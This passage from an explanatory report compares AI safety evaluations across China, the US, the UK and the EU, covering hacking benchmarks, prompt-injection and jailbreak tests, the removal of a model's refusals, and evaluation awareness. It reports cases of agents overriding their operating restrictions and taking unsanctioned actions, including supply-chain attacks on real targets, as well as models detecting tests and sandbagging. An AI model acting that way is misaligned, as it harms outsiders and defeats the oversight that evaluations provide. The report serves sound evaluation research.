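An operator that averaged all four into one "safety score" would get a meaningless number, because a model could raise its score by becoming better at hacking.

### China's separate platforms

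BAAI handles security separately from FlagEval, which mainly ranks models by capability. In May 2026, BAAI released FlagSafe with Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other partners to bring together research projects on the security of large models. Taibo lists three research directions: attacking models to find weaknesses (the "red team"), defending them (the "blue team") and studying their internal workings (the "white box" view).

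Only FlagSafe's red-team work resembles a safeguard evaluation. Blue-team work should lead to better defences, and white-box research could help to explain why a model refuses some requests and grants others. Taibo's launch announcement mentions neither scores nor a leaderboard, and it is unconfirmed whether FlagSafe publishes any. It seems to be more a meeting place for researchers than a scoring platform like FlagEval.

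Because security testing is separate from the FlagEval rankings, a developer can easily advertise a high rank without a security result. But the separation also lets researchers share successful attacks with each other without putting them on a public ranking site.

The OpenCompass team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory also describes no safety test among its datasets, but other researchers at the laboratory work on safety testing. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyFlow*, developed a system of AI agents that builds safety benchmarks automatically. They argued that existing benchmarks took too much manual work, overlapped heavily and were too easy.

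Outside these platforms, a Chinese national standard sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. In a note to its translation *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that fierce competition between Chinese companies makes it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are. Companies must also file or register their models and services with the authorities.

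In December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security reported on its inspections of filed models and services. According to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), most operators still focused their safeguards on making models say fewer wrong things and lacked verifiable control over how people used the output and where data went. More than 60% of the companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. The bureau said that filing is a condition of entry and does not prove that a model is safe.

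Fangcun AI, a private Chinese company, tested the safety of DeepSeek's 4.1 model and found large improvements over earlier versions, with results close to those of leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. It also found cases in which the model prioritised finishing a task over following its operating restrictions. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argues that an agent can now do harm at any point while it works, which a test that marks only the final answer would miss. Fangcun develops AI safety products and so benefits from such concerns, but AISI has found similar behaviour in American models.

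### Three kinds of result for GLM-5.2

Unlike BAAI, CAISI covered capability, agent security and safeguards in one report in July 2026, on Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. On CAISI's combined scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking ability.

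Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs. The main dangerous-capability result came from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in a browser's code and tests how powerful an attack it can build. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

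The agent security test, HijackEval, checks whether an outsider can take control of an agent. The model works as an office assistant with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain an attacker's instructions. CAISI counts how often the agent carries them out. For each model, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured the most effective one on another set. Using the same scenarios for both steps would have inflated the result, because the attack that does best on one set may have done so partly by luck.

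None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The search covered only one attacker task and one route into the agent, so it supports a rough ordering at best.

The safeguard results depended on the type of request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed, so a successful jailbreak doesn't always produce a useful answer. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had up to 300 turns to develop a working attack.

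CAISI attributes the difference to framing, because the 30 requests stated a malicious purpose and the ten tasks did not. Security staff do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that refused all of it would be of little use to them. The sample was also small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks at random would have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

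On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, without checking accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted the same as a correct one. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on, but added no filters to the Chinese models because people who run them on their own computers would have none. The comparison therefore reflects the difference between hosted and downloaded models as well as differences in training.

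### Safeguards that users can remove

People who download an open-weight model can change it, including the parts that make it refuse. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for these models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

An experiment on GLM-5.3, the next version, shows how large the difference can be. CAISI rated its hacking ability as very high for an open-weight model on 17 September 2026. Later that month, Anthropic published the results of altering the model to weaken its refusals, using about $4,400 of computing time. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that the altered model refused only about 2%, 3% and 12% of requests on three public safety tests. Its science scores stayed the same, and some of its hacking scores fell by only a few per cent. The result suits Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's,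 but other laboratories can check it because the weights are public.

Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the refusals would reveal less. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight models of proteins. The filtering worked and was selective, but further training could undo it.

For an open-weight model, the dangerous-capability score is therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, while the safeguard score mainly describes how the model behaves when people use it unmodified.

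### A joint test of Kimi K3

Timing also matters for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after publication. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, while Moonshot still controlled the weights.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, full control over what the target computer runs, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the leading American models completed 28.5.

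Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can do it, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two best models also had ten attempts each, and one completed the attack six times and the other seven. Kimi K3's built-in protections did not stop it from trying to develop attacks.

Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and Kimi K3's place on the combined hacking scale is based on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2's score of 24% also differs from the 21.4% (standard error 0.9 points) that CAISI had reported two weeks earlier on the same benchmark, and neither publication explains the change. Kimi K3's eight-point lead is about three times this difference, so the order of the two models is probably right, but results on this benchmark seem to vary more than the published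 errors suggest.

### GPT-6 Astra and the hardest test network

By April 2026, only one model had completed The Last Ones. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards against hacking disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an infrastructure fault cut one run short. The times and costs in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

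| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | No successes |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | No successes |

A model that succeeds less than about 78% of the time would have a 5% chance or less of twelve successes in a row. The institute also saw the models carry out original security research, which had not happened on any of its earlier test networks.

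The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. Unlike most company networks, this one was small, had no real users and used no cloud services.

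The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' skill on this network, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It is less convincing for outside attacks on a defended company, because the mistake and the missing defenders made the task easier.

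Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre also said, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The best models always pass it, so only time and cost distinguish the two Astra models. AISI plans a new version with stronger isolation and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

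Other tests measure how well the safeguards work when they are on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a company also needs to watch for repeated attempts. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk.

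### Whether safety scores just follow capability

Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. They used principal component analysis to reduce each model's capability benchmark results to one number, then checked how closely safety scores correlated with that number across models. Scores on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge correlated strongly. A developer could therefore present a routine gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. Scores for other safety properties correlated weakly with capability, and more capable models had more worrying knowledge of hazardous subjects.

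The relationship between safety scores and capability differs between the four kinds of test. Truthfulness questions test knowledge, so stronger models do better almost automatically. Dangerous-capability scores are designed to rise with capability, but higher scores are worse for safety. In the Hong Kong ranking, which covers mostly refusals and harmful requests, safety scores shared only about 41% of their variation with language ability and 22% with academic knowledge. Much of the variation may therefore come from other factors, such as how much effort a developer put into safety.

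Later evidence on safeguards suggests that the developer's effort matters more than the model's ability. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but neither model's protections stopped it from developing attacks. Britain's technology department (DSIT) reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Newer models are also more capable, so safeguards and capability improved together. But protection still varied between companies, and the testers found some way past every system.

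Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 so that its refusals nearly disappeared, and most of its ability remained. A test of refusals therefore can't be just a test of capability. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the refusals and then measured capability.

*ForesightSafety Bench* suggests that too much specialisation in one kind of ability can make a model less safe, based on the poor results of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. One model is weak evidence for a general trade-off. DeepSeek may have given that version less safety training, and the Claude models in the same test combined strong ability with very low failure rates.

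A model may tell fewer falsehoods because of safety work or because it knows more. The difference matters to a government judging whether safety will improve by itself as models get stronger, though some buyers won't care about it. An operator can help by printing safety and capability scores side by side, so that readers can compare the safety of models with similar ability. Readers can do this with CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 but not with FlagEval's rankings.

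### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. It can detect a test from invented names, unusually tidy files or a network that nobody uses.

Models that recognize when they are being tested are a bigger problem for conduct tests than for capability tests. A model can't solve a hard mathematics problem just because it knows the problem comes from a test. But a conduct test is meant to measure what a model does when it believes the situation is real, so recognizing the test changes the behavior being measured.

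Suppose a model breaks the rules in a fraction m of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, the tester will measure a rate of

(1 − r) × m.

With m at 10% and r at 50%, the measured rate is 5%. If the next version breaks the rules just as often but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 2%. The developer could honestly report that the measured rate had fallen by more than half, although the model's conduct had not changed.

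Capability tests can also mislead, because a model could deliberately do badly to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this. An operator can look for sandbagging by checking whether the model does better with different prompts or further training. Conduct is harder to check, because good behaviour in a test looks the same whatever the reason for it.

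Agents can find clues about who is testing them. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. The experiment did not settle whether a model would use such information to behave better.

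On 28 July 2026, AISI staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a test of hacking ability. The agents being tested had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The exercise was not designed to test conduct, but it exposed behaviour that a staged test might have missed.

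The figure of about 8% doesn't apply to the products people use, because of the missing filters and the nature of the task. An agent may also have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. In that case, believing it was in a test would have made its behaviour worse, and the formula above would not apply, because it assumes that recognising a test only improves behaviour.

AISI later examined why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attacked part of the supply chain, meaning software that other people depend on. In September, AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations are much safer, and testers can repeat them under the same conditions, but they give the model more clues that it is being tested. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which protects outsiders but makes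 the environment less realistic.

### Compliance scores and the Commission's own tests

COMPL-AI is an open set of benchmarks mapped to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. INSAIT (2024), one of its makers, reported that most models did well on tests for harmful content and toxicity, where companies had already concentrated their efforts. Copyright and users' privacy were hard to benchmark, and INSAIT suggested refining the regulation to make them easier to test.

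Matching the EU AI Act's requirements to benchmarks takes judgement. For example, the Act requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems, but doesn't name a benchmark or a pass mark. If a model scores 50% on cybersecurity, someone still has to decide whether that is appropriate. A European Commission spokesman welcomed COMPL-AI as a first step in translating the Act into technical requirements, but this did not amount to adopting it.

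The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the information from the company is not enough to establish whether the company complies. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

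COMPL-AI is voluntary and open, so a company can run it in advance, fix any problems and run it again. But the company also knows what the test contains and can train its model for it. The Commission can choose its own tests and look inside a closed model, while COMPL-AI's users can look inside a closed model only if it is theirs. A good score on COMPL-AI or PanEval wouldn't bind the Commission, and PanEval's scope excludes certifying compliance.

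COMPL-AI's published results mostly concern harmful content, fairness and resistance to manipulation. For the most powerful models, the EU's code of practice concentrates on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A company that expects the AI Office to examine such a model would therefore learn more from repeating CAISI's and AISI's published tests than from raising its COMPL-AI score.
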